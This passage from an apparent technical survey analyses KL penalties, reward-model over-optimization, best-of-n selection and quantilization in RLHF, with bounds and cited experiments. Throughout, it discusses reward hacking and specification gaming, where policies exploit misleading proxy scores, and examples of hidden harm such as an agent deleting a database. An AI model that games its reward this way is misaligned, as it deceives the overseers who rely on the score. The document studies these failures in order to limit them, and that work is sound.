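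The KL divergence is also over weights in one column and over responses in the other, and 5 nats is tiny for the weights of a language model. The compressed mathematics student model of Zhu and colleagues takes about 5,400 nats to describe, and for that value the formula for sampling error gives a β of about 0.000007.

The formula for reward error is hard to use in practice because the designer must know the final divergence in advance. In the Gaussian example, training to 5 nats takes β = 0.32, but for errors with σ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.16. Lowering β to 0.16 raises the divergence to 20 nats, for which the formula gives 0.08, and so on without end. If the errors are light-tailed and vary less than the reward does, the guaranteed gain in true reward, (s − σ)√(2KL), also keeps growing, so the inequality doesn't provide a stopping point. To choose one, the designer has to set a limit on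 the divergence or know more about where the reward model fails.

Tuning β on the same prompts widens the margin slightly, from 0.063 to about 0.07 in the example with n = 1,000 if β is chosen from seven values listed in advance. Trying several values of λ in the inequality for a fixed reward error requires no correction, because there is no sample to overfit. But training a policy with each value and keeping the policy that scores best on a shared set of prompts does require a correction for sampling error, because the prompts are used to select the policy.

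*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for two separate coefficients, one to limit departure from the base policy and one to guard against uncertain rewards. It considers an adversary who can lower the reward of each response, subject to a KL penalty. If the uncertainty about a response's reward is Gaussian with standard deviation u, and c is the coefficient on the adversary's penalty, the cautious reward is the estimate minus u²/(2c). This deduction grows with the reward model's uncertainty, whereas the ordinary KL penalty depends only on how much more likely a response has become. For simplicity, the paper sets the two coefficients equal in its own method.

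Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, also add caution to the KL penalty. Their algorithm estimates the reward from a finite data set that the base policy produced, then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate before applying the Gibbs formula. To come within ε of the best value of the KL-regularized objective, it needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, where earlier methods needed 1/ε² or data that covered every policy.

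They also prove that the number of examples must grow in proportion to the largest density ratio between the optimal policy and the base policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that ratio can be as large as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. So even with the KL penalty, the learner needs data on the responses the fine-tuned policy will favour.

### A bound for the whole pipeline

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, jointly bound sampling error, reward error and the error from how trainers compute the KL penalty. They compare the objective a designer measures with the one the designer wants. The measured objective uses the learned reward, n prompts with K responses each, and a KL penalty estimated from those responses. Because some rare responses have extreme log density ratios, the trainer clips each log ratio to between −τ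 and τ. The desired objective uses the true reward, the whole distribution of prompts and the exact KL divergence.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the two objectives is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than the sum of three terms:

| Source of error | Bound |
|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ) · (√(A/(2n)) + √(A/(2nK))), where A = KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ) |
| Reward shift | average of C under Q × root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution |
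| KL clipping | β × average amount by which the size of the log ratio exceeds τ |

P and Q are distributions over weights, and their divergence appears only in the sampling term. Extra responses per prompt shrink only the part that contains K. If every response takes the same amount of compute, one response per prompt is the best use of a fixed budget. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, four responses per prompt is best.

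If the designer saves M checkpoints during training, evaluates them all on fresh prompts and keeps one, KL(Q‖P) is ln M under a uniform prior. With n = 1,000, K = 4, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.151 for a single checkpoint and 0.182 for one chosen from ten. Tang and colleagues also derive a formula for the divergence after stochastic gradient descent by treating the weights late in training as Gaussian noise around a local optimum.

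The proof picks the best λ after seeing Q. This does no harm when the designer selects a single checkpoint, because the divergence is known beforehand. For other choices of Q, the term needs a few extra nats, as in the bound without λ.

**Reward shift.** The factor C measures how far the policy has moved from the data that trained the reward model. It is the root-mean-square density ratio between the two distributions, which equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The average error under the policy equals the average, under the training distribution, of the density ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of their root-mean-square values, which gives the bound. Tang and colleagues split C into a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in responses, since the two have different remedies.

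C can be much larger than the √(2KL) in the inequality for sub-Gaussian errors. If the prompts are unchanged and the base policy produced the training data, C is at least exp(KL/2), which is about 12 for a divergence of 5 nats. But the bound with C assumes nothing about the size of the errors except that their mean square is small.

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of the base policy's responses correctly and overrates the other 1% by one point. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1. A policy that produces only the overrated responses has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and an average error of 1. C is 10, so the chi-squared bound is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the actual average error. Putting σ = 0.1 into σ√(2KL) gives 0.30, which is far too low, because these errors are not sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.1. The smallest σ that works is about 0.33, and with that value the inequality also gives about 1.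 A designer who sets β from the reward model's typical error will therefore make the penalty too weak if the model is badly wrong about a few responses.

More data does not shrink the clipping term, because clipping changes the objective. A lower τ reduces the sampling term but increases the clipping term. Tang and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, the best τ clips a share of responses that depends only on n, K and δ. In the example above, that share is 14%, and with 100 times as many prompts it falls to 1.4%. They call setting τ this way from the evaluation data a heuristic, because their theorems require τ to be fixed beforehand.

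Raising β makes the sampling and clipping terms larger, and β does not appear in the reward-shift term. A stronger penalty can improve this bound only indirectly, by keeping the policy close to the reward model's training data and so reducing C. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small C. If a policy gives 1% probability to a response that the base policy produces once in 100 million times, the KL divergence can be as low as 0.13 nats while C is about 100.

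The theorem assumes that the reward model's training distribution includes every response the policy can produce, that C is finite, that the log ratio has a finite average size, and that the prior does not depend on the evaluation prompts or responses. Tang and colleagues report no experiments. A designer could not compute the full bound in practice, because the reward-shift term contains the reward model's error relative to the true reward. That error cannot be determined from the usual training data, which records which of two responses people prefer.

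## Does measured over-optimization follow the KL charge?

Measured results follow the KL charge at first. In experiments where the true reward is known, optimizing a learned reward initially raises the true reward roughly in proportion to √KL, as it would if the learned reward's errors were light-tailed. With further optimization, the true reward often falls while the learned reward keeps rising, which is called *over-optimization*. The KL divergence alone isn't enough to predict how severe this gets, because policies with the same divergence can have very different true rewards.

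The easiest method to check is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. We know the number of candidates and have a formula for the KL divergence, so we can compare the charges based on each.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Give each response a percentile u, the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower. If there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a response drawn from the base policy. The highest of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The base policy's density is 1, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio. Averaging its logarithm over the responses that best-of-n selects gives

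KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u under best-of-n is −1/n. For large n, this is about one nat less than ln n. The saving arises because the n draws are random, so best-of-n sometimes returns a mediocre response.

Many papers used this formula as if it were always exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. A language model can produce the same response several times, and duplicates add no new options to choose from. In their example, where the base policy has two equally likely responses, best-of-10 has a true divergence of 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. The formula grows without limit as n increases, even though the true divergence never exceeds ln 2.

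They also show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is at most 2n(n − 1)δ too high. For n = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion, that is 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long responses but can be far off for one-word answers. Mroueh extends the upper bound to continuous outputs, such as those of image generators.

### Two charges for the same noise

Suppose all responses are equally good and each score has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The winner's excess score is then entirely due to selection bias, as in the optimizer's curse.

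| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | Winner's average excess | KL charge, σ√(2KL) | Counting charge, σ√(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54σ | 1.67σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 3.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 4.86σ | 5.06σ | 5.26σ |

Both charges give valid upper bounds on the average excess, but the KL bound is closer. At n = 10, the KL bound is 9% too high and the counting bound is 39% too high. At n = 1,000, they are 6% and 15% too high. The KL bound isn't exact because best-of-n uses slightly more KL divergence than necessary. At n = 1,000, it uses 5.91 nats to reach an average excess of 3.24σ, which a Gibbs distribution would reach with 5.25 nats.

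The difference is much larger when samples repeat. Suppose the base policy has only two equally likely responses, each with its own fixed error. Best-of-1,000 then almost always returns the higher-scoring one, whose average excess is 0.56σ. The KL charge is at most 1.18σ, but the counting charge is still 3.72σ.

### The first measurements

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true reward, and asking people to judge enough responses is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its comparisons of pairs of responses to train smaller *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

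With d = √KL, two curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

- for best-of-n, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Drawing more samples than that lowers the gold reward.

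Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The curve then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty acted like early stopping. This is limited evidence against the theory, because the Gibbs distribution's advantage at a given divergence is only in the learned proxy reward, and in these runs the extra proxy reward seems to have been error. Gao and colleagues also warned that the result could be sensitive to training settings, and their algorithm already discouraged large changes from one update to the next.

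### What later experiments found

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, it found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples.

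They also derived a limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL divergence, σ is now the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part, σ√(2K), follows from the same argument as the limit on reward error. The second part uses counting again. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the quality of any others, so the expected gain is at most the expected advantage of the best relevant response among those 2M.

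If pM is large, doubling the number of comparisons raises the second limit by about 0.7 nats, so the designer can usefully allow only about that much more KL divergence. The formula assumes independent Gaussian rewards, and p is hard to measure for a real model.

The peak gold reward grew slowly with M. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. For that proxy, we can rule out fast growth but can't determine the exact shape. The results were similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an approximation to the Gibbs distribution.

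Over-optimization also occurs with reward models that write out their judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on such judges' verdicts. A separate 32-billion-parameter model rated the stories on the Elo scale, which turns pairwise wins into a single number. With a trained 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. With a judge of the same size that answered immediately, the rating peaked at 961.

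The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but usually produced worse policies. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The result still shows that a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't determine how well it works as a training signal.

A KL penalty can help keep training stable even if, as in the 2022 experiments, it doesn't improve the best reward available at a given divergence. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the usual penalty with an objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to the base policy. Training with the KL penalty remained stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but without it, learning rates above 10⁻⁷ consistently caused rapid over-optimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

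### What does the square root show?

The initial rise in proportion to √KL fits a light-tailed model of the errors, but a perfect reward model would produce the same shape if the true rewards were Gaussian. The square-root shape may therefore come from the distribution of the true rewards rather than from the errors.

The later fall in true reward is more informative. If the true reward and the error were independent and Gaussian, the true reward would keep rising however far the optimization went, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, something else must explain their falling curves. They attribute the steady loss, which affects α, mainly to noise, and most of the decline, which β describes, to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

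If the proxy reward grows in proportion to d, the fitted best-of-n curve implies that the gap between proxy and gold contains a term βd², which equals β × KL. For any fixed σ, a charge of σ√(2KL) would then be too small once the KL divergence is large enough. One possible cause is an error with a heavier tail than a Gaussian. For exponentially distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's noise is on average 4.19 above the mean at n = 100 and 6.49 above it at n = 1,000, and this excess grows almost one for one with the KL divergence.

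But the curve could also fit an error that is bounded and gets worse on unusual responses. Any bounded error satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition if σ is large enough, and the experiments stop at about 10 nats. The measurements therefore neither confirm nor refute the bound's assumptions. They also leave out any mistakes the gold model makes about what people want.

### Stopping at the right point

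*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the *hacking threshold* as the point beyond which more optimization lowers the true reward. For a Gibbs distribution, as λ increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and score among the policy's current responses. Raising λ helps as long as higher-scoring responses still tend to be better, so the threshold is where the covariance reaches zero.

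Khalaf and colleagues also give a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, the average true reward rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 around n = 45, and reaches 0.95 by n = 3,000.

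For best-of-n, the theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without that assumption, a designer should test a wide range of n before concluding that more samples would do harm.

*Soft best-of-n* gives finer control by drawing n responses and picking one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 it samples from the base policy, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Another variant, *Best-of-Poisson*, draws a random number of responses and keeps the best. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the Gibbs distribution's at the same average score.

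In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading for the top 5%. Soft best-of-n with the best λ then had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. They also trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences, with up to 25% of the labels wrong. Tuning λ avoided the decline there too. When a proxy was always at odds with the gold model, the best choice was λ = 0, which makes no use of the proxy. Tuning requires some examples with known true rewards, so the method still needs trustworthy judgments.

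Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the divergence of soft best-of-n by

KL ≤ ln(n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−λR))),

where rewards lie between 0 and R. With R = 1 and λ = 2, the divergence is at most 2 nats however many samples the selector draws. Ordinary best-of-n reaches 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

They also bound the *regret*, which is how far the selected response's average true reward falls short of the best possible. The bound for ordinary best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error on any response. The bound for soft best-of-n depends on an average that gives extra weight to large errors, plus a term for not always choosing the top scorer. This tradeoff explains why a moderate λ can be best, but the bounds can be too loose to use for choosing λ. For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, 1% of responses have an error of 1,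 and the top-scoring and truly best responses each make up 1% of the base policy's output. Both bounds then exceed 1, the largest possible regret.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft selection with a 1-billion-parameter language model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

### Subtracting uncertainty

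Soft selection gives less weight to every score, whereas Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They then use the network's prediction error on a new response as an estimate of uncertainty, and subtract a multiple of it from the response's score.

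The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems. The small network was trained only on responses to training problems from GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics questions. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward model | Uncertainty only | Reward model minus uncertainty |
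|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On the two less familiar sets, picking the most typical response without using the reward model worked best. The reward model's scores had become misleading there, and subtracting uncertainty only partly corrected for this. Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model favoured a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the uncertainty penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it.

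A larger prediction network predicted the features with about half the error, but accuracy at n = 512 fell from 82.2% to 80.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a network can't flag unusual responses if it predicts them well too.

### Equal KL, unequal harm

The BIG-Bench Hard results also show that selectors with the same KL divergence can do very different amounts of harm. The formula for best-of-n depends on n but not on the score, so if there are no ties, all three selectors have a divergence of 5.24 nats at n = 512. Their accuracies are 1.7%, 22.1% and 11.0%.

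A KL charge covers the worst-case error for a given amount of change from the base policy, but the actual error depends on which responses become more likely. Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses are excellent and another 1% are poor but receive the same high score. Shifting all the probability to either group gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, but the shift to the excellent group improves the responses, while the shift to the poor group produces only error. Even a small change can do harm if the base policy is already close to a response that exploits the score, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

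Changes that don't affect the reward, such as a preference for one synonym over another, can also increase KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

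Two methods with the same KL divergence can also give rare responses very different probabilities. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any response by at most n. If the base policy produces a disastrous response once in 100 million times, best-of-1,000 produces it at most once in 100,000 times, even if the reward model gives it the highest score. A trained policy with the same divergence as best-of-1,000, 5.91 nats, has no such limit and could produce that response 36% of the time.

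## What does quantilization charge for the same selection?

Unlike a KL penalty, quantilization caps the density ratio of every response. If errors are light-tailed, the bound on a quantilizer's error is no larger than for any other policy with the same KL divergence. The cap also bounds hidden harm of any size, but this second bound grows exponentially with the divergence.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in a 2016 paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. A *quantilizer* ranks the base policy's options by score and draws at random from the top fraction q, measured by their probability under the base policy. With q = 0.01, it draws from the highest-scoring options that together make up 1% of that probability, and keeps their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it is the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer limited to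 options the base policy can produce.

*New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, presents quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, or accepting any option that is good enough. An ordinary satisficer might pick the same harmful option every time if its score is high enough. A quantilizer picks at random, so an option that is very rare under the base policy stays fairly rare.

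### The cost bound

Quantilizing takes the options in the top q fraction of the base distribution, divides their probabilities by q, and sets all other probabilities to zero. If an option straddles the cut-off, it gets the remaining probability. No density ratio can therefore exceed 1/q.

Suppose each option y has a hidden cost c(y) that the score ignores. The cost is never negative, and its average under the base policy is k. Then

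average cost under the quantilizer = sum of Q(y)·c(y) ≤ sum of base(y)·c(y)/q = k/q.

The middle step replaces Q(y) with its upper bound, base(y)/q, which is valid only because c(y) is never negative. The expected cost is at most 10 times the base policy's when q = 0.1 and 100 times when q = 0.01.

Say an agent manages a company's data, and its base policy deletes a million-dollar database once in a million actions, for an average cost of $1 per action. If deleting the database gives the highest score, a maximizer does it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most once in 10,000 actions, for an average cost of at most $100 per action.

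*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The chosen apple is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected it. If the heap holds 10,000 apples and we choose at random from the 100 that look best, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 1%, however good it looks.

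No tighter bound is possible without more information about the costs. If all the cost falls evenly on the top 1% of options, each of them has a cost of 100k, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of exactly 100k.

### Why no other policy scores higher

Taylor's second result is that the quantilizer's average score is at least as high as that of any other policy whose average cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's for every non-negative cost function.

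The proof first shows that the requirement caps every density ratio at 1/q. If a policy gave some option more than 1/q times its base probability, we could define a cost that falls only on that option, and the policy's average cost would exceed the limit. The policy also can't choose options that the base policy never produces, because a cost on one of them averages zero under the base policy, which makes the limit zero.

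The designer then has a total probability of 1 to distribute and can give each option y at most base(y)/q. The quantilizer achieves the highest average score within these limits by giving the best option its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

Best-of-n meets the same requirement with q = 1/n, because its density ratios are at most n. If scores are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average score is 2.51 for best-of-100 and 2.67 for the quantilizer with q = 0.01. Both have an average cost of at most 100k.

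### How small should q be?

The cost bound assumes that costs are never negative, that the designer has an upper limit on k, and that an option costs the same whichever policy chose it. Assuming a limit on k means trusting the base policy on average. The bound needs no sample or failure probability, and it holds however costs relate to scores.

To turn it into a guarantee about true reward, let c(y) be the amount by which the score overrates y, or zero if the score doesn't overrate it. Then k is the average overrating under the base policy, and

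average true reward ≥ average score − k/q.

The table shows this guarantee for Gaussian scores with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and k = 0.01.

| q | Average score | Charge, k/q | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.026. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the guaranteed reward there equals the score at the cut-off. As q falls further, the charge rises faster than the average score, so the guarantee gets worse. The KL inequality for light-tailed reward errors gave no such limit on q.

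### The same 4.6 nats

If there are no ties and no single option straddles the cut-off, every option the quantilizer can choose has a density ratio of 1/q. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it equals ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. Otherwise the divergence can be smaller. For example, if the top-scoring option has a base probability of 3%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always chooses it, and the divergence is ln(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats.

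How much those 4.6 nats can cost depends on what the designer knows about the errors:

| q | KL (nats) | Light-tailed errors with mean zero | Errors with root-mean-square r | Non-negative cost averaging k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.15σ | 3.2r | 10k |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 3.03σ | 10r | 100k |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 3.72σ | 32r | 1,000k |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 5.26σ | 1,000r | 1,000,000k |

The light-tailed penalty, σ√(2KL), grows as the square root of the divergence, while the cost bound, k·exp(KL), grows exponentially. In the column for root-mean-square errors, the chi-squared bound from the analysis of reward shift grows as exp(KL/2).

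In the database example, k is $1 and the quantilizer's cost bound is $100. To treat the same cost as a light-tailed error, we would need σ of about $190,000, so the KL charge would be about $580,000. A policy limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats can come fairly close to that figure, since it can delete the database in 38% of its actions, for an average cost of $380,000.

For ordinary noise, the KL charge is much smaller than the quantilization bound. If every score has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average overrating under the base policy is 0.4σ. For q = 0.01, the quantilization bound is then 40σ, while the KL charge is 3.03σ and the actual error is at most 2.67σ.

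If a score's error is the sum of a light-tailed part and a rare, possibly enormous part, a quantilizer bounds the average of both, and the total is at most 3.03σ + 100k. A KL penalty bounds only the first term, because the average log probability ratio can be small even when a few ratios are very large. For Gaussian scores, the Gibbs distribution with a divergence of 4.6 nats makes a response six standard deviations above average about 800,000 times more likely, while the quantilizer makes it 100 times more likely.

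The Gibbs distribution does have a higher average score, 3.03 instead of 2.67. A chi-squared penalty is a compromise between the Gibbs distribution and the quantilizer. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's density ratio grows exponentially with the score. Under a chi-squared penalty, it is zero up to a threshold and then grows linearly. A quantilizer's ratio is constant above the cut-off. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the chi-squared penalty to select among a language model's responses through a form of rejection sampling, without further training.

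### When hidden rewards can be good

The cost bound assumes that an option's hidden effects can only be bad. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) asked what happens if an option's hidden reward can also be positive. The true reward is the score plus the hidden reward, and the designer knows only that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the base policy, which here consists of human demonstrations.

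| Hidden reward of any option | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilizer | average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c | Maximizer or imitator | the larger of (top score − c) and (base policy's average score − k) |
| No limit | Imitator | base policy's average score − k |

With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's bound. A positive c weakens the bound considerably, because good surprises can offset bad ones in the base policy's average. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could lose up to 99c even if k is zero.

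If hidden rewards have a lower limit but no upper one, no value of q between 0 and 1 gives a better guarantee than the better of the imitator and the maximizer. Any strategy is a mixture of the base policy and some other policy that avoids at least one of the base policy's options. An adversary can put a large hidden reward on an avoided option and a loss of c on everything the other policy does. The mixture's guarantee is then at most a weighted average of the imitator's and the maximizer's. With no limit in either direction, any departure from the base policy could be arbitrarily bad.

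The last row and the guarantee in terms of overrating use different definitions of k, which is why they seem to disagree about whether pleasant surprises need an upper limit. In Carey's k, gains cancel losses. If the designer can instead limit the average of the losses alone, Taylor's bound applies however large the gains are. That limit is harder to establish for a base policy whose ordinary actions often turn out very well or very badly. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that quantilizers do poorly in this case.

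### Three experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with misleading scores. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right, while the true goal was to reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, a one-legged robot scored points for leaning forward when it was supposed to travel without falling. Video Pinball used the game's own score, but the designer disliked a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers.

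People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations for the three environments, respectively. Carey ranked the demonstrations by the misleading score and trained networks, the quantilizers, to imitate the top fraction q, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. Reinforcement learning agents trained on the score exploited it in all three environments, and the quantilizers achieved higher true rewards than those agents.

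Quantilizers had mixed results compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q gained little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although the paper's abstract says that quantilization outperformed the baselines. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball.

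Small samples may be part of the explanation, since the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Carey also notes that the networks only approximate the quantilizer's distribution. A network that imitates a few good runs can behave in ways that no demonstrator did, and then the cap on density ratios no longer holds.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

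A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued in 2021 that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit in n bits. The contributor considered quantilizers a failure because researchers had already decided that restricting an AI's output was not a satisfactory way to control it.

One half of the argument shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. It assumes that the base policy favours short descriptions, so that any strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of at least 2^(−(n + a)), for some constant a. The optimizer's choice then has at least this probability, so a quantilizer that uses 2^(−(n + a)) as its q can select only strategies that score at least as well as that choice.

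The other half shows that the optimizer can match the quantilizer. Imagine a fixed pseudo-random list of draws from the base policy. If we go a few times 2ⁿ draws down the list, we will almost certainly find one in the top 2⁻ⁿ. The optimizer can specify that strategy by its position on the list, which takes about n bits plus a constant. The constant includes a description of the base policy, so it is small only if the optimizer can refer to that policy in a few bits.

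The two also have the same KL term. In the Occam bound, an n-bit name contributes n·ln 2 nats, which equals the quantilizer's ln(1/q) when q = 2⁻ⁿ. The argument therefore describes well how much selection a quantilizer performs.

The cost guarantee still holds, because the comparison is between scores, not costs. Suppose a disastrous strategy has the highest score and a 20-bit description, but a base policy modelled on people would choose it once in a trillion times. The 20-bit optimizer would always choose it, while the quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁰ would choose it at most about once in a million times.

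That difference comes entirely from the base policy. If the base policy gives every strategy with a 20-bit description a probability of about one in a million, the quantilizer may also choose the disaster every time. The bound still holds, but k includes one disaster per million draws, and the bound is a million times k. So the argument is a fair warning about small q, because a quantilizer that selects as hard as a strong optimizer can have a bound too large to be useful.

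### Many steps

MIRI's announcement also lists repeated games as a weakness of quantilization. An agent that quantilizes each of 100 steps at q = 0.9 discards only the worst tenth of its options at each step. But density ratios multiply across steps, so a whole run can become (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000, times as likely as under the base policy. KL divergences add, which gives 10.5 nats for the run. The resulting bound is 4.6σ for a light-tailed error in the run's total score, but 38,000k for a hidden cost that depends on the whole run.

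To keep the ratio for the run at 100, the agent would have to use q = 0.955 at every step. It could also quantilize complete runs, which caps the ratio at 1/q regardless of their length. For example, suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum, and the base policy picks both uniformly. Quantilizing each number at q = 0.125 gives an average score of 1.875 and a joint ratio of 64, while quantilizing the pair at the same q gives an average score of 1.67 and a joint ratio of 8.

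The ratios compound only if the harm depends on a combination of steps. If each step causes its own harm, which depends only on the action taken at that step, the ordinary bound applies to each step and the total is at most k/q. For 100 steps at q = 0.9, that is 1.11k.

Combinations of actions can cause very large harm, as one of Taylor's examples shows. An agent decides every minute whether to buy or sell a share, and the base policy picks each with 50% probability. Another computer happens to record the decisions as ones and zeros and later runs them as a program. Doubling the probability of one decision each minute is enough to let the agent write any program, including a dangerous one.

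**Quantilal control.** In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a version of quantilization for tasks with many steps. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action. The hidden cost is a sum of non-negative penalties, one for each visit to a state, with later visits usually counting less. Let k be the average penalty under the base policy. The quantilal policy maximizes

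average reward − k × (largest ratio, over all states, of the policy's share of time there to the base policy's).

The shares use the same time weighting as the penalties. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 5%, the ratio is 5, however long the run is. The second term is the worst hidden penalty that the assumptions allow, which occurs when the whole penalty falls on the state with the largest ratio.

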